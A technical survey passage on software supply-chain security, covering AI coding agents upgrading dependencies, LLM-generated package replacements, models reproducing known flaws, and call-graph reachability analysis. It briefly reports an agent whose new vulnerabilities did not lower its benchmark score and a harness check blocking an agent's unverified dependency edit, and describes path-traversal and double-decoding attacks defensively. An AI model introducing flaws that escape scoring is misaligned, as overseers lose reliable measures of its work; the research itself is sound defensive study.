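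Transitive vulnerabilities were harder to remove. One test project, a tool that generates web applications, used the package minimist both directly and through another package, mkdirp. Completely removing one of the project's vulnerabilities required upgrading both packages. Across the benchmark, successful upgrades by Claude Code alone removed 62% of the vulnerabilities in direct dependencies but only 28% of those in transitive ones. With Snyk's data, successful upgrades removed 59% of the transitive vulnerabilities.

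The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of a scanner. The researchers used Snyk's database both to supply the advice and to judge the result, so an agent that followed another database could fail because the two disagreed. They also blocked GitHub to stop agents from copying the real fix, but this kept Claude Code from reading release notes there. The assisted version received the recommended release as well as the scanner, so the results do not show the scanner's effect alone. Each agent attempted each upgrade only once.

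The recommended version alone passed fewer upgrades than Claude Code alone, but the two together passed far more than either. Version advice and the ability to repair code seem to complement each other, though they may not be enough for large changes. Even with Snyk's data, Claude Code passed only 61% of major upgrades, compared with 88% of smaller ones.

Snyk's own agent, which used the same model and findings, passed 90.2% of all upgrades. However, 62 of its attempts introduced new vulnerabilities, about twice as many as for either version of Claude Code, and these vulnerabilities did not lower its score.

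### Checks that run without being asked

A harness can also run a check before every change to a manifest, so that the check does not depend on the model's judgement. YUL, the tool that blocks outdated dependencies, works this way. In one test, Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a non-existent Java package without looking it up in the registry. Claude Code followed the instructions, but YUL blocked the edit.

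How the harness presents the result can affect whether the model accepts it. Claude Code labels YUL's messages as feedback from an automatic check, and its built-in instructions are to treat such feedback as coming from the user. OpenCode returned the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying its source. This may be why DeepSeek sometimes raised the possibility of an attack and Opus never did, although the models also differ in other ways.

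Such a check misses dependencies whose declarations it cannot read. YUL missed two outdated Rust dependencies because they were listed in a part of the manifest that applies only to a particular version of Windows. A better parser could fix that, but some Python projects build their dependency list by running code. DeepSeek added one dependency this way, and YUL could not have found it without running the code.

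## Generated code in place of a library

If an agent writes the code itself instead of adding a package, a manifest check has nothing to examine. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (Singla and Davis, 2026) proposes doing this deliberately. A model would write only the functions a project needs, as part of the project's own code, and the package would disappear from the manifest.

### The case for replacing a package

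Removing a direct dependency also removes the packages it brought in. If the web application in the earlier example drops package A, then B and C leave the tree too, along with the flaw in C. But if another package in the application needs C, then C stays and the developers have gained little.

Projects also tend to use only a small part of each package. Singla and Davis had an agent running Claude Opus replace nine npm packages, each in 20 public repositories. The original packages exported 82.1 functions and other items on average, while the replacements exported 5.6, or 6.9%. Two very large packages, lodash and zod, dominate this figure, and the average of the nine packages' individual percentages is about 13%. Exports are only a rough measure of how much code a project needs. The replacements for change-case, which converts text between naming styles, exported only 0.4 items on average,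 perhaps because the agent often wrote the conversion directly into the file that used it.

Finally, writing the missing part takes much less work than it used to. Singla and Davis needed to convert mathematical formulas into Microsoft Office's format. Adding an existing converter would have meant vetting it, checking its licence and installing Java on their servers. Instead, Claude wrote a converter in an hour, with 1,400 lines of code and 1,500 lines of tests.

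In 166 of the 180 npm cases, every test, build and other check that had passed before the replacement still passed afterwards. The agent had no failures with nanoid, which generates random identifiers, or with zod, which validates data. It did worst with lodash, a general utility library, where four of the 20 replacements failed at least one check. Singla and Davis chose only repositories with working tests or similar checks, and their result holds only for behaviour that those checks cover.

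### Python packages rebuilt on the standard library

*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) describes a larger collection of replacements called zerodep. Its 44 Python modules were written with the help of language models, mainly Claude and OpenAI's o-series. Each module is a single file that imports nothing outside Python's standard library, and most imitate a popular package. They replace packages such as PyYAML, which reads configuration files; httpx, which makes web requests; PyCryptodome, which encrypts data; and part of the image package Pillow. The collection has no replacements for packages such as NumPy and PyTorch, whose value depends on fast compiled code.

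The researchers tested correctness by giving each module and the original package the same inputs and counting any difference in output as a failure. All 44 modules passed these tests, partly because developers and models kept repairing each module until it did. Results varied much more on human-written tests that the models had not seen.

| Module | Purpose | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| yaml | Reads and writes YAML files | 67 of 67 |
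| dotenv | Loads settings from a file | 53 of 56 |
| markdown | Converts Markdown text | 80 of 110 |
| retry | Repeats failed operations | 7 of 36 |
| filelock | Stops programs from using a file at once | 0 of 13 |

Ding and Stevens blame the worst results on specifications that did not define details such as parameter names. In 33 of 40 modules, the tests also depended on names that the specification had not required. They regard this as an omission rather than a defect, but existing code that relied on those names would still fail.

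Speed was measured as the original package's time divided by the module's time, and any ratio between 0.5 and 2 counted as equal performance. Nineteen modules were consistently faster than the originals, 11 were about equal and six were consistently slower. For the other eight, the result depended on the operation. The faster modules mostly leave out layers of general-purpose code, while the slower ones are compared with compiled code. The PNG image module was 7 to 45 times slower than Pillow, and the AES encryption module was 300 to 17,000 times slower than PyCryptodome.

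A second version of the AES module passes the work to the operating system's copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and is faster than PyCryptodome. However, the project now depends on OpenSSL without listing it in its manifest or lockfile.

Ding and Stevens report that the collection eliminates 88 transitive packages, which are maintained through 128 PyPI accounts that an attacker might take over. They counted everything pip installs, including the replaced packages themselves, so perhaps 50 of the 88 are transitive in the usual sense.

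None of the original packages had a known CVE in the version tested, so replacing them removed no known vulnerability. The study also counts zero CVEs in the new modules, but that count is zero "by construction" because they contain no third-party code, and it doesn't measure whether the new code is safe.

### Protections that tests leave out

A mature package contains fixes for attacks that someone has already tried or reported, and a model that works from the package's documentation and tests can miss those fixes. Cloudflare's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* (2026) describes how the internet company used AI in early 2026 to build vinext, which recreates the programming interface of the web application framework Next.js. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) lists 24 security problems in vinext that Hacktron's AI scanner found and a researcher validated by hand, four of them rated critical.

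Next.js does not share a stored response with other users if the request contained login details. According to Hacktron, this rule appears in neither the documentation nor the tests, and vinext lacked it, so one user could receive another's profile. In another case, vinext decoded web addresses twice and ran the application's login check in between. The address `/%2561dmin` did not match `/admin` during the check but became `/admin` after the second decoding, so vinext served the protected page.

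Hacktron sells its scanner, but others also found flaws in vinext. The chief executive of Vercel, which makes Next.js, posted as @rauchg that the company's researchers had confirmed seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. There is far more room for such mistakes in a framework than in a single function. But vinext is a public package, and its maintainers fixed the problems Hacktron reported. A generated function in a private project is unlikely to get this much attention.

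Parsers, which turn outside input into data that a program can use, are poor candidates for replacement because an attacker can choose the input, and ordinary tests cover only a few of the strange inputs an attacker might try. Cryptography is also a poor candidate, because comparing outputs can show that an encryption function gives the right answer, but not whether its running time reveals anything about the key. Even code that generates random identifiers can be risky to replace. The nanoid replacement that Singla and Davis print uses a secure source of randomness, but one with a predictable source might well have passed the same tests.

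### How often models reproduce known flaws

Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, asked chatbots to write a JavaScript file server without third-party libraries. A flawed version of this program has circulated in tutorials and forum answers since about 2010. It appends the requested path to the server's folder path without checking that the result stays inside the folder, so a request containing `../../etc/passwd` can reach files outside it. Browsers normally remove the `../` parts before sending a request, so developers who test the server in a browser don't notice the flaw.

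Eight chatbot configurations each generated ten programs, and 76 of the 80 were vulnerable when attacked. When the prompt specified a secure server, 56 of 80 were still vulnerable. The chatbots, which included GPT-3.5, are now very old, so current models may do much better.

Other studies gave models the code surrounding a known mistake and let them continue. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) tested Copilot on real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code about 33% of the time and the repaired code about 25%. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on bugs in general and found that 44.44% of the bugs the models wrote were identical to the historical ones.

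A match does not prove that the model memorised the flaw, because it may have made the same common mistake independently. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) examined pairs of buggy and repaired code and found that about 67% did not appear in the model's training data. For the rest, the training data was more likely to contain the repair than the bug. However, access to a repair may not prevent the flaw. *SoK* (2025) used 200 real vulnerable functions and found that models given the patched code as an example reproduced the flaws no less often than models given the vulnerable code.

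*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) distinguished memorization from coincidence more carefully. It compared two versions of the same model, only one of which had been through the training stage that contained the functions under study. Both versions completed each function from its opening. Coding agents then ran the completions and the original on about ten inputs.

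For 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the model and dataset, only the version with the extra training wrote code that behaved like the original but looked different. Comparing the text missed more than 90% of the functions that the agents flagged. The researchers did not select vulnerable functions, so these percentages don't measure how often models reproduce flaws. They found more memorisation of functions that had many similar versions in the training data, which suggests that models may memorise popular library functions more often.

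None of these studies measured how often a current model reproduces a vulnerable function from a library. There is better evidence that more recent models repeat their own mistakes. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) generated 1,050 programs with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. For each model, they built a table of the flaws that usually accompany visible features such as a login page. An attacker could use this table to guess an application's flaws without seeing its code.

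In the best case, at least one guessed type of flaw was correct in 85.67% of applications from a category left out of the table. The flaws were code scanner warnings, and not all would be exploitable. Changing models may not help much either. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found that nine of 17 classes of vulnerability appeared in code from all three AI tools it tested.

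### Who learns about a flaw in package C

Suppose the maintainers of C announce the flaw in its unpacking function and release version 3.2.6. One project imports C 3.2.5. In another, a model wrote a near-copy of the function to avoid needing C, and the copy has the same flaw.

| | Project that imports C | Project with a generated near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the lockfile | C 3.2.5 | None |
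| Result of an SCA scan | Warning about the CVE | No warning |
| Automatic update | Dependabot can propose C 3.2.6 | No package to update |
| Author of the repair | C's maintainers | The project's own developers |

The scan warns developers who import C even if they never unpack an archive, but it misses the near-copy, even though that application may unpack files from strangers every day. Attackers can also read the advisory, and may try the same attack on any application that accepts archives. If the model happened to write the function correctly, the project with the near-copy is safer than the one that imports C, but the scan reports nothing about the near-copy whether or not it has the flaw.

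The near-copy could receive its own CVE identifier if somebody found the flaw in it. But the CVE Program's rules advise against assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, which include most internal software. For public products, the rules call for separate identifiers if the products don't share the vulnerable code or if it is unclear whether they do, which may well be the case when a model has rewritten the code. If a model put the same flaw into 500 public programs, the flaw could therefore receive hundreds of identifiers, and a user who looked up one would not necessarily find the others.

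The flawed file server shows how hard it is to warn everyone affected without a shared package. Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for the pattern, ran the programs they found and successfully attacked 1,756 projects. Each project had its own copy of the code, so updating one package would not have helped, and the team had to contact maintainers project by project. Of the flaws they reported, 14% were fixed.

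Singla and Davis recommend recording where each replacement came from, so that its owners can follow later changes to the original package. The record could include the package's name and version, but someone still has to watch for advisories. Developers could also add the near-copy to an SBOM.

Another option is to search for the copies. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes a tool that looks for functions similar to known vulnerable ones, then uses a language model to check whether the flaw is still there. By June 2025, open-source maintainers had accepted 75 of the fixes the tool generated. General code scanners are a weaker substitute for advisories. *LLMVul* (2026) cites a study of 3,500 generated programs and code fragments in which six scanners together detected only 7.6% of the vulnerabilities that formal methods had proved to exist.

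### When replacement lowers the risk

Replacement is most likely to lower the risk when the function is small, has a precise specification and never handles input from an attacker. Developers should also be able to test it thoroughly against the original, and the replacement should remove the old package from the dependency tree. Ding and Stevens advise keeping a package if the project needs many of its features, if its speed depends on compiled code, or if such testing is impractical.

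Replacing a package with generated code gives up few future fixes if nobody maintains the package, and can remove harmful code if the package is malicious. *Lexo* (2025) used GPT-5 mini to regenerate ten libraries, some from real attacks and some built to fool a language model, and found by manual inspection that the attacks were gone. One of the libraries was flatmap-stream, a malicious package that an attacker had added as a dependency of the popular package event-stream.

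Replacing a library function with generated code hides the risk without removing it if the new function has the same flaw and nobody follows the advisories for the old one. Package C's unpacking function is a poor candidate for replacement because it handles files that an attacker can supply. Keeping C and updating it to 3.2.6 is safer.

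## Dependencies between functions and how reachability is computed

Suppose two web applications use package A. The restore application unpacks backup archives that users upload, while the export application only creates archives for users to download. Both have C 3.2.5 in their dependency trees, so an SCA tool prints the same warning for both, although only the restore application runs C's flawed unpacking function. Function-level auditing tries to tell such applications apart by working out which functions can call which, across every package in the tree.

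### What a function-level dependency is

A function-level dependency exists when a function in one package may call a function in another. If `readArchive` in package B contains a call to `unpack` in package C, then `B.readArchive` has a function-level dependency on `C.unpack`. Developers may also say that B "uses" C when they mean one of the other relations in this table.

| Relation | Example | What follows |
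|---|---|---|
| Package dependency | B's manifest lists C | Installing B also installs C |
| Import | A file in B loads C | C's functions are available to that file |
| Function-level dependency | `B.readArchive` contains a call to `C.unpack` | `unpack` may run when `readArchive` runs |
| Execution | A user uploads an archive and `unpack` runs | The call happened at least once |

None of these relations guarantees the next. B's manifest may list C even though no file in B loads it. A file may load C without calling any of its functions, although in JavaScript and Python loading a package runs any code outside its functions. A call may be in a branch that handles a rare error and never run in practice.

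Installing A also installs B and C, but a function in A depends on a function in C only if a chain of calls connects them. If A calls only `B.writeArchive`, the call from `B.readArchive` to `C.unpack` does not affect A. Whether a flaw in C matters to an application therefore depends on which of A's functions the application calls.

### The argument for auditing functions

Boldi and Gousios (2020), in *Fine-Grained Network Analysis for Modern Software Ecosystems*, argue that information about whole packages is often too imprecise to act on, and that function-level dependencies would make it more reliable. The case for auditing functions rests on three premises:

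1. Most package-level warnings concern code that the application never calls.
2. An analysis can determine well enough which functions the application can reach.
3. Developers can safely give an unreachable flaw low priority.

If all three are true, developers should check each warning for reachability and deal with the reachable flaws first.

Studies of unused packages give the first premise indirect support. *A Comprehensive Study of Bloated Dependencies in the Maven Ecosystem* (2020) examined 9,639 Java packages and found that they did not use 75.1% of their dependencies, most of them transitive. *Bloat beneath Python's Scales* (Drosos, Sotiropoulos et al., 2024) found that 1,302 popular Python projects did not use more than half of their dependencies. It also found that 15% of the known defects in PyPI packages were in unused parts of packages that projects did use. A flaw in unused code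 is unreachable, but packages with known vulnerabilities may be used more heavily than average. Testing the premise properly requires tracing calls to the flawed functions.

No program can compute a perfect call graph for every other program, according to the documentation for the Go programming language, so every tool approximates. Including calls that never happen produces false warnings that waste developers' time. Missing real calls is usually worse, because it can lead developers to ignore a flaw that attackers can reach.

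The third premise holds only until the code changes. If a developer or coding agent adds an upload feature to the export application, `C.unpack` becomes reachable even though the manifest and lockfile stay the same. The analysis therefore must be rerun whenever the application's own code changes, while an SCA scan needs rerunning only when the dependencies or advisories change.

Even if all three premises hold, updating the package may be less work than finding out whether the flaw is reachable, especially when a lockfile update is enough, as it is for C 3.2.6. Reachability analysis is more useful when the fix has to wait for new releases of B and A.

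Function-level dependencies can also reveal packages that a project could remove, which gets rid of the flaw instead of postponing the repair. Maintainers seem receptive to such removals. In the Maven study, open-source projects accepted 18 of the 21 proposed removals they answered. Python projects accepted 30 of 36 from Drosos and colleagues.

### The algorithm

An auditor needs the joined call graph of the application and all its packages. Let V be the set of functions in this graph and E the set of possible calls, where (f, g) ∈ E means that f may call g. Let S be the entry points, the functions where execution can start, and F the functions that contain the flaw. The vulnerability is reachable if there are functions v₀, v₁, …, vₖ such that

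v₀ ∈ S, vₖ ∈ F, and (vᵢ₋₁, vᵢ) ∈ E for every i from 1 to k.

In words, some chain of possible calls leads from an entry point to a flawed function. This pseudocode looks for one:

```
audit(application, advisories):
    tree  = exact packages and versions from the lockfile
    graph = join the call graphs of the application and of each package in tree
    start = entry points of the application

    caller = { f: none, for each f in start }
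    queue  = start
    while queue is not empty:
        f = remove the first function from queue
        for each g that f may call according to graph:
            if g is not in caller:
                caller[g] = f
                add g to the end of queue

    for each advisory that matches a package in tree:
        flawed = functions that the fixing commit changed
        if flawed is empty:
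            report "function unknown: keep the package-level warning"
        else if some f in flawed is in caller:
            report the chain from f back to an entry point
        else:
            report "no path found"
```

The loop is a breadth-first search. It visits every function one call away from an entry point, then every function two calls away, and so on, which makes the chain it reports as short as possible. Each function enters the queue at most once, so the search stays fast even in a large graph. Most of the difficulty is in preparing the inputs.

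The tool resolves the dependency tree first because a package's functions, and the calls between them, can change between versions. It then builds a call graph for each package, usually by static analysis, which reads the code without running it. Dynamic analysis instead records calls while the program or its tests run, so it includes only real calls but misses any that don't occur during that run.

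To join the graphs, the tool must label each function with its package and version, because two packages may both have a function called `parse`, and an npm tree may contain two versions of the same package. B's graph contains a call to `unpack` in some version of C. The tool replaces this with `unpack` in C 3.2.5, the version the resolver selected.

Advisories often don't name the flawed function, so researchers infer it from the commit that fixed the flaw. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* describes a typical procedure. A program follows the links in an advisory to the fixing commit, lists the functions that commit changed, and marks them as vulnerable in every affected version that contains them. A flaw can have more than one fixing commit. Wu, Yu and colleagues collected 1,078 patches for 832 CVEs in *Understanding the Threats of Upstream Vulnerabilities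 to Downstream Projects*.

A fixing commit can be an unreliable guide to which functions are vulnerable. If C's maintainers add a safety check to `unpack` and rename a variable in `pack` in the same commit, the tool marks both functions, and the export application gets a false warning. If they repair the flaw by changing a settings file, the commit changes no function, so the tool has no function to search for.

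The entry points depend on what the auditor is examining. A web application's entry points include the functions that handle requests from users. A library's developers don't know which of its functions other people will call, so the auditor normally starts from every public function. If a public function in A leads to `C.unpack`, the flaw is reachable when the auditor examines A as a library, even though it may be unreachable from a particular application that uses A.

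### The same flaw in two applications

The joined graph for both applications contains these two chains:

```
A.importBackup -> B.readArchive  -> C.unpack  (flawed)
A.exportBackup -> B.writeArchive -> C.pack
```

The applications differ only in which of A's functions they call. The table shows the functions that the search adds at each step.

| Step | Restore application | Export application |
|---|---|---|
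| Entry point | `restoreBackup` | `downloadBackup` |
| 1 | `A.importBackup` | `A.exportBackup` |
| 2 | `B.readArchive` | `B.writeArchive` |
| 3 | `C.unpack` | `C.pack` |
| Result | Path to the flawed function | No path found |

The restore application's developers learn how their code can reach the flaw. If they can't update C yet, they could switch off `restoreBackup` until they can. The export application's developers can leave the update for their next routine maintenance.

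The second result would change if `C.pack` called `C.unpack` to check each finished archive, because the export application would then have a path to the flawed function too. An attacker might still be unable to exploit it, because the application would only unpack archives it had made itself.

### Class hierarchy analysis

In the example, each call names exactly one function. Object-oriented languages such as Java also allow dynamic dispatch, in which the function called depends on an object that exists only while the program runs.

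Suppose the packages were written in Java and B had two kinds of task, `ReadTask` and `WriteTask`, each with its own `run` method. `ReadTask.run` calls `C.unpack`, and `WriteTask.run` calls `C.pack`. `A.exportBackup` calls `task.run()`. The declaration of `task` allows either kind, but the export application always uses a `WriteTask`.

Class hierarchy analysis (CHA) resolves such a call by finding every class that belongs to the declared type. It adds edges from `A.exportBackup` to both `ReadTask.run` and `WriteTask.run`. The search then finds a path to `C.unpack`, and the export application gets a false warning.

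Class hierarchy analysis (CHA) is popular for large studies because it is fast. It needs only the list of classes and their relationships, and doesn't track which objects the program creates or where it passes them. For ordinary method calls, it also finds every possible target as long as all the classes are available. However, the resulting graph includes many calls that never happen, and a single false edge can connect an application to large parts of a package that it doesn't use.

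More precise methods take longer to run. Rapid type analysis ignores classes the program never instantiates. This would remove the false warning if the export application never created a `ReadTask`, but not if it created one for some other purpose. Variable type analysis (VTA) tracks the types that can reach each variable, and could show that `task` holds only a `WriteTask`.

### From one npm flaw to whole registries

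*Software Ecosystem Call Graph for Dependency Management* (Hejderup, van Deursen and Gousios, 2018) proposes building one call graph for an entire registry. The graph would record each function's package version and the commit it came from. Maintainers could then see which other packages a flaw or a planned change would affect.

They tried the idea on minimatch, an npm package that matches file names against patterns and had a flaw in its `parse` function. More than 36,000 packages resolved to a vulnerable version, directly or indirectly. The researchers picked one, globwatch, and recorded the function calls made during its tests. They found two call paths from globwatch to `parse`, one of which passed through four other functions in minimatch. This showed that the method could find a path, but they did not determine how many of the other packages had one.

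*Präzi* (Hejderup, Beller and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to crates.io, Rust's package registry. The researchers built call graphs for 142,301 package releases, which took ten days on four servers. They had to compile every release because crates.io hosts only source code. About a third of the indexed releases are missing from the graphs, mostly because they did not compile. The combined graph for February 2020 has 44 million functions and 216 million possible calls, about half of which cross from one package to another.

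Joining the graphs revealed targets for dynamic calls that could not appear in any single package's graph. Suppose one package has a function that can save any object that has a method for converting it to text, and another package defines such an object. Neither package refers to the other, but an application that uses both could pass the object to the function. Präzi therefore looks for possible targets again after joining the graphs. Dynamic dispatch accounts for nearly 80% of the edges in the individual call graphs, because one call in the code can have many possible targets.

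On average, a package called at least one function in 78.8% of its direct dependencies but in only 40% of its transitive ones. Package-level data therefore overstates the use of transitive dependencies far more than that of direct ones. Still, up to 30% of all packages on crates.io could reach a single function in one of the most central packages, so a flaw in that function would matter even to an auditor who ignores unused code.

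The EU funded a larger project, FASTEN, from January 2019 to June 2022, with a budget of about €3.2 million, according to BALab's *FASTEN*, a project page from a Greek research laboratory. FASTEN covered Java, C and Python. CORDIS's *Fine-Grained Analysis of Software Ecosystems as Networks*, the project's final report, describes how it combined static call graphs with calls recorded from running programs, since static analysis alone misses some calls. FASTEN also built connections to package managers so that developers could use the results in their daily work.

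Many projects share the same popular packages, so a registry-wide analysis repeats a lot of work if it starts from scratch for each project. To avoid this, Keshani (2021), in *Scalable Call Graph Constructor for Maven*, built and stored one partial call graph per package, then joined the stored graphs on request. The program resolved dynamic calls between packages using a combined list of all the classes in the dependency tree.

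In a test on ten Java dependency trees with 605 dependencies, a conventional tool called OPAL took 18 minutes and 46 seconds. Keshani's method took 13 minutes and 8 seconds, or 8 minutes and 34 seconds if all the partial graphs were already stored. Almost all of those 8 minutes and 34 seconds went on joining the graphs, which storing them does not avoid. The benefit depends on how much the trees overlap. For one tree with 49 dependencies, Keshani's method took a second longer than OPAL when it had to build the graphs first.

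### Three million Java package versions

*On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, which Keshani co-wrote, is the largest test of the claim that most warnings concern unreachable code. It covers about 3 million package versions from some 200,000 Java projects, released on Maven Central between September 2021 and September 2022. The researchers checked the dependencies of these versions against 1,306 vulnerability reports.

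For each version, they resolved the full dependency tree and built a call graph with OPAL, using class hierarchy analysis (CHA). They treated every non-private method of the package as an entry point, then searched breadth-first for a path to a vulnerable function. The analysis took about two months on a server with two 64-core processors.

| | Package versions | Share of all versions | Share of exposed versions |
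|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | about 3,000,000 | 100% | – |
| Vulnerable package anywhere in the tree | about 1,190,000 | 40% | 100% |
| Vulnerable direct dependency | about 369,000 | 12% | 31% |
| Call path to a vulnerable function | about 14,100 | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Some of these figures have to be calculated because the study reports its results in several forms. It gives the number of exposed versions as "about 10⁶", 1.1 million and 40% of the dataset. It also reports that 233,430 versions, or 19.6% of all exposed versions, were exposed to the most common vulnerability, which implies a total of 1.19 million. It gives the number of versions with a call path only as 10^4.15, or about 14,100.

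The study's summary reports that fewer than 1% of packages have a call path to vulnerable code, while its introduction gives 1.2%. Both are correct, since the 14,100 versions with such a path make up 0.5% of all versions and 1.2% of the exposed ones. The summary also states that about a third of packages count as vulnerable only if the analysis includes transitive dependencies. The table's figures put that share closer to 27%, because 821,000 versions had no vulnerable direct dependency.

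The results varied widely between vulnerabilities. This table shows six of the ten that exposed the most versions.

| Vulnerable package | Exposed versions | Versions with a call path | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| jackson-databind | 233,430 | 1,153 | 0.5% |
| netty-codec-http | 142,177 | 90 | 0.06% |
| kotlin-stdlib | 82,060 | 32 | 0.04% |
| netty-codec | 57,535 | 525 | 0.9% |
| dom4j | 47,820 | 1,438 | 3.0% |
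| spring-webflux | 38,882 | 572 | 1.5% |

The dom4j flaw had 16 times as many versions with a call path as the netty-codec-http flaw, but a security team that ranked these flaws by the number of exposed versions would deal with netty-codec-http long before dom4j.

Transitive dependencies matter at function level too. Checking only direct dependencies would have found 56% of the versions with a call path, compared with 94% for checking three levels deep. Stopping at three levels would save a lot of computing time, because trees with three levels had a median of 24 dependencies, while those with six or more had a median of 147. The researchers suggest this limit for large surveys but warn that it may be unacceptable for security checks, since it misses some vulnerabilities.

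CHA and the broad choice of entry points inflate the 1.2% figure by adding paths that no real program would follow. Static analysis also misses some calls, which lowers the figure. Vulnerabilities without an identifiable fixing commit lower it too if the researchers included them in the package-level count, because the search had no function to look for.

The figure also describes published packages, most of them libraries, and counts a project once for each release, so it doesn't measure the share of warnings that are false in a typical application. A much smaller study, which Hejderup and colleagues cite in *Präzi*, manually examined 60 JavaScript projects that had received a vulnerability warning and found that 75% did not call the flawed code. The other 25% did, about 20 times the Maven share. Both studies support the claim that most warnings concern code the project doesn't call, but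 their estimates of that majority differ widely.

### Govulncheck

The Go team offers a function-level scanner, govulncheck, as a standard tool for developers. Running `govulncheck ./...` in a project's folder reports known vulnerabilities that the code can reach. The team announced its vulnerability service in September 2022 and released version 1.0.0 of the scanner in July 2023 (Qiu, 2023, *Govulncheck v1.0.0 is released!*).

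The scanner relies on a database that names the vulnerable functions. The Go security team collects reports from the National Vulnerability Database, GitHub and package maintainers. It then reviews each entry, including the function names, according to Go's overview of the service. If C were a Go package, the relevant part of its entry might look like this:

```json
"ecosystem_specific": {
  "imports": [
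    {
      "path": "example.com/package-c/archive",
      "symbols": ["Unpack"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The `path` field identifies the part of C that contains the flaw, and `symbols` lists the vulnerable functions. According to Go's description of the format, an entry can also name the operating systems and processor types on which the flawed functions appear. If an entry lists no functions, govulncheck treats every program that imports the package as vulnerable, so the omission leads to extra warnings rather than missed ones.

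Govulncheck starts its search from the program's main function, its initialisation functions, and every function or method the project exports. It builds the call graph with VTA. VTA needs a rough call graph to start from, so the tool builds one with CHA, runs VTA on it, and then runs VTA again on the improved graph.

In an example from Go's documentation, a function E calls the method `Foo` on an object it receives. Two types, X and Y, have this method, but only Y's version leads to vulnerable code. A function B passes an X to E. CHA would report a false path from B through E to Y's method, while VTA tracks the X and rules that path out. VTA still flags B, because E also calls another function that creates a Y and calls its method. Both analyses therefore warn about B, but a developer who followed CHA's false path would look for the problem in the wrong place.

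By default, the tool shows one call path for each vulnerability, giving priority to short paths with few dynamic calls. The path can show that the vulnerability matters less than it seems. For example, if only a test calls the vulnerable function, the path starts in that test, and the developers may decide the fix can wait.

Go's documentation says that false paths are uncommon but gives no rate. Govulncheck can also scan a compiled program without its source code, but compiled programs lack detailed information about calls, so the tool can't show a call path and may report functions that the program never uses.

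The scanner's exit code, the number a command returns to signal success or failure, can mislead an automated system. According to Go's command documentation, govulncheck returns a success code whenever it outputs results in one of several machine-readable formats, however many vulnerabilities it finds. A coding agent or build server that requests JSON output therefore has to read the results to determine whether the scan found any.

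Go's vulnerability database has no severity ratings such as "high" or "critical", because the team considers them misleading. A flaw that crashes a parser may be critical if strangers supply the input, but hardly matters if the parser only reads the program's own settings. A call path helps developers judge this for themselves, but it doesn't show where the input comes from.

### Newer results for Python and JavaScript

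Declared variable types help a tool work out which function a call runs, and Java and Go code has them while Python and JavaScript code mostly doesn't. Python packages also often include compiled libraries written in languages such as C, and a call graph that covers only the Python code leaves out the calls inside those libraries.

*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) joins the Python call graph to one for the compiled libraries. The researchers looked for popular Python packages whose latest release included a compiled library with one of a selected set of CVEs. In 39 packages, the Python code could reach the vulnerable function. These packages have more than 47 million combined monthly downloads.

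In the Python study, checking reachability reduced false positives by 48% on average and by up to 97% for some libraries. The average reduction is much smaller than one might expect from the Maven study, but the two are hard to compare because the Python study covers only compiled libraries with selected flaws.

Scanning a whole registry this way is still slow for Python and JavaScript. *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) describes a tool for npm and PyPI that processes about three packages a minute. At that speed, the 3.9 million packages that npm had in September 2023 would take about two and a half years. By comparison, the Maven study averaged about 35 package versions a minute on its large server. The npm and PyPI tool also traces calls only within each dependency. *Hidden Amplifiers* leaves joining the call graphs across packages to future work, because packages can load each other in ways that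 make the names hard to match.

They saved only the 20 highest-ranked functions in each package, but found that functions with known CVEs did not cluster among those 20. A tool therefore can't safely save space by keeping only the highest-ranked functions.

A single application can produce a very large graph. *CAPE* (2026), which describes a system for ranking vulnerabilities, built one for the AI agent OpenClaw with 162,448 function-level nodes and almost 1.6 million links. The links include imports and class relationships as well as calls. CAPE marks each link as static or dynamic and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1, so an analyst can see which links in a path are uncertain.

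## Calls that reachability analysis misses

When an analysis finds that a flaw is unreachable, developers can postpone the update only if the analysis has not missed a call. *CAPE* scores only the links already in a call graph, so its scores do not reveal missed calls.

### Soundness and precision

A call graph is sound if it contains every call that can happen in some run of the program. It is perfectly precise if it contains no impossible calls. *PyCG* (2021), which presents a call-graph tool for Python, uses the word "complete" for the second property. Few graphs of real programs have both properties, so researchers measure how close a graph comes. Let T be the set of calls in the tool's graph and G the set of calls that can really happen. The definitions that Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024), in *Total Recall?*, use are then:

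precision = |T ∩ G| ÷ |T|

recall = |T ∩ G| ÷ |G|

A sound graph has a recall of 100%. Improving one measure often costs the other. Suppose a Python package chooses between C's two functions like this:

```python
actions = {"pack": C.pack, "unpack": C.unpack}

def run(settings, archive):
    chosen = actions[settings["action"]]
    chosen(archive)
```

The last line calls the function named in the application's settings file, which is `unpack` in the restore application and `pack` in the export application. A tool that doesn't read settings files can add edges to both functions, in which case it misses nothing but gives the export application a false warning. If the tool adds neither edge, its graph contains no false calls, but it finds no path for the restore application, which unpacks strangers' files every day.

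A better analysis can sometimes avoid this choice, for example by tracking the value of `action` when it appears in the code. In theory, moving from class hierarchy analysis (CHA) to a more precise method removes only false edges. Zhong, Wold and Windmann (2026), in *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth*, tested such expectations in four Java analysis frameworks and found that they often fail. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) found that more precise algorithms also removed real calls. But *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) found that added precision had little effect on recall in Java programs.

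### Where the missing calls come from

Tools mostly miss calls where the code doesn't name the function it calls.

| Feature | How the call happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | The program looks up a class or function by a name stored as text | `Class.forName(name)` in Java |
| Dynamic import | The program works out which file or package to load while it runs | `importlib.import_module(name)` in Python |
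| Callback | One piece of code passes a function to another, which calls it later | A function that runs when a download finishes |
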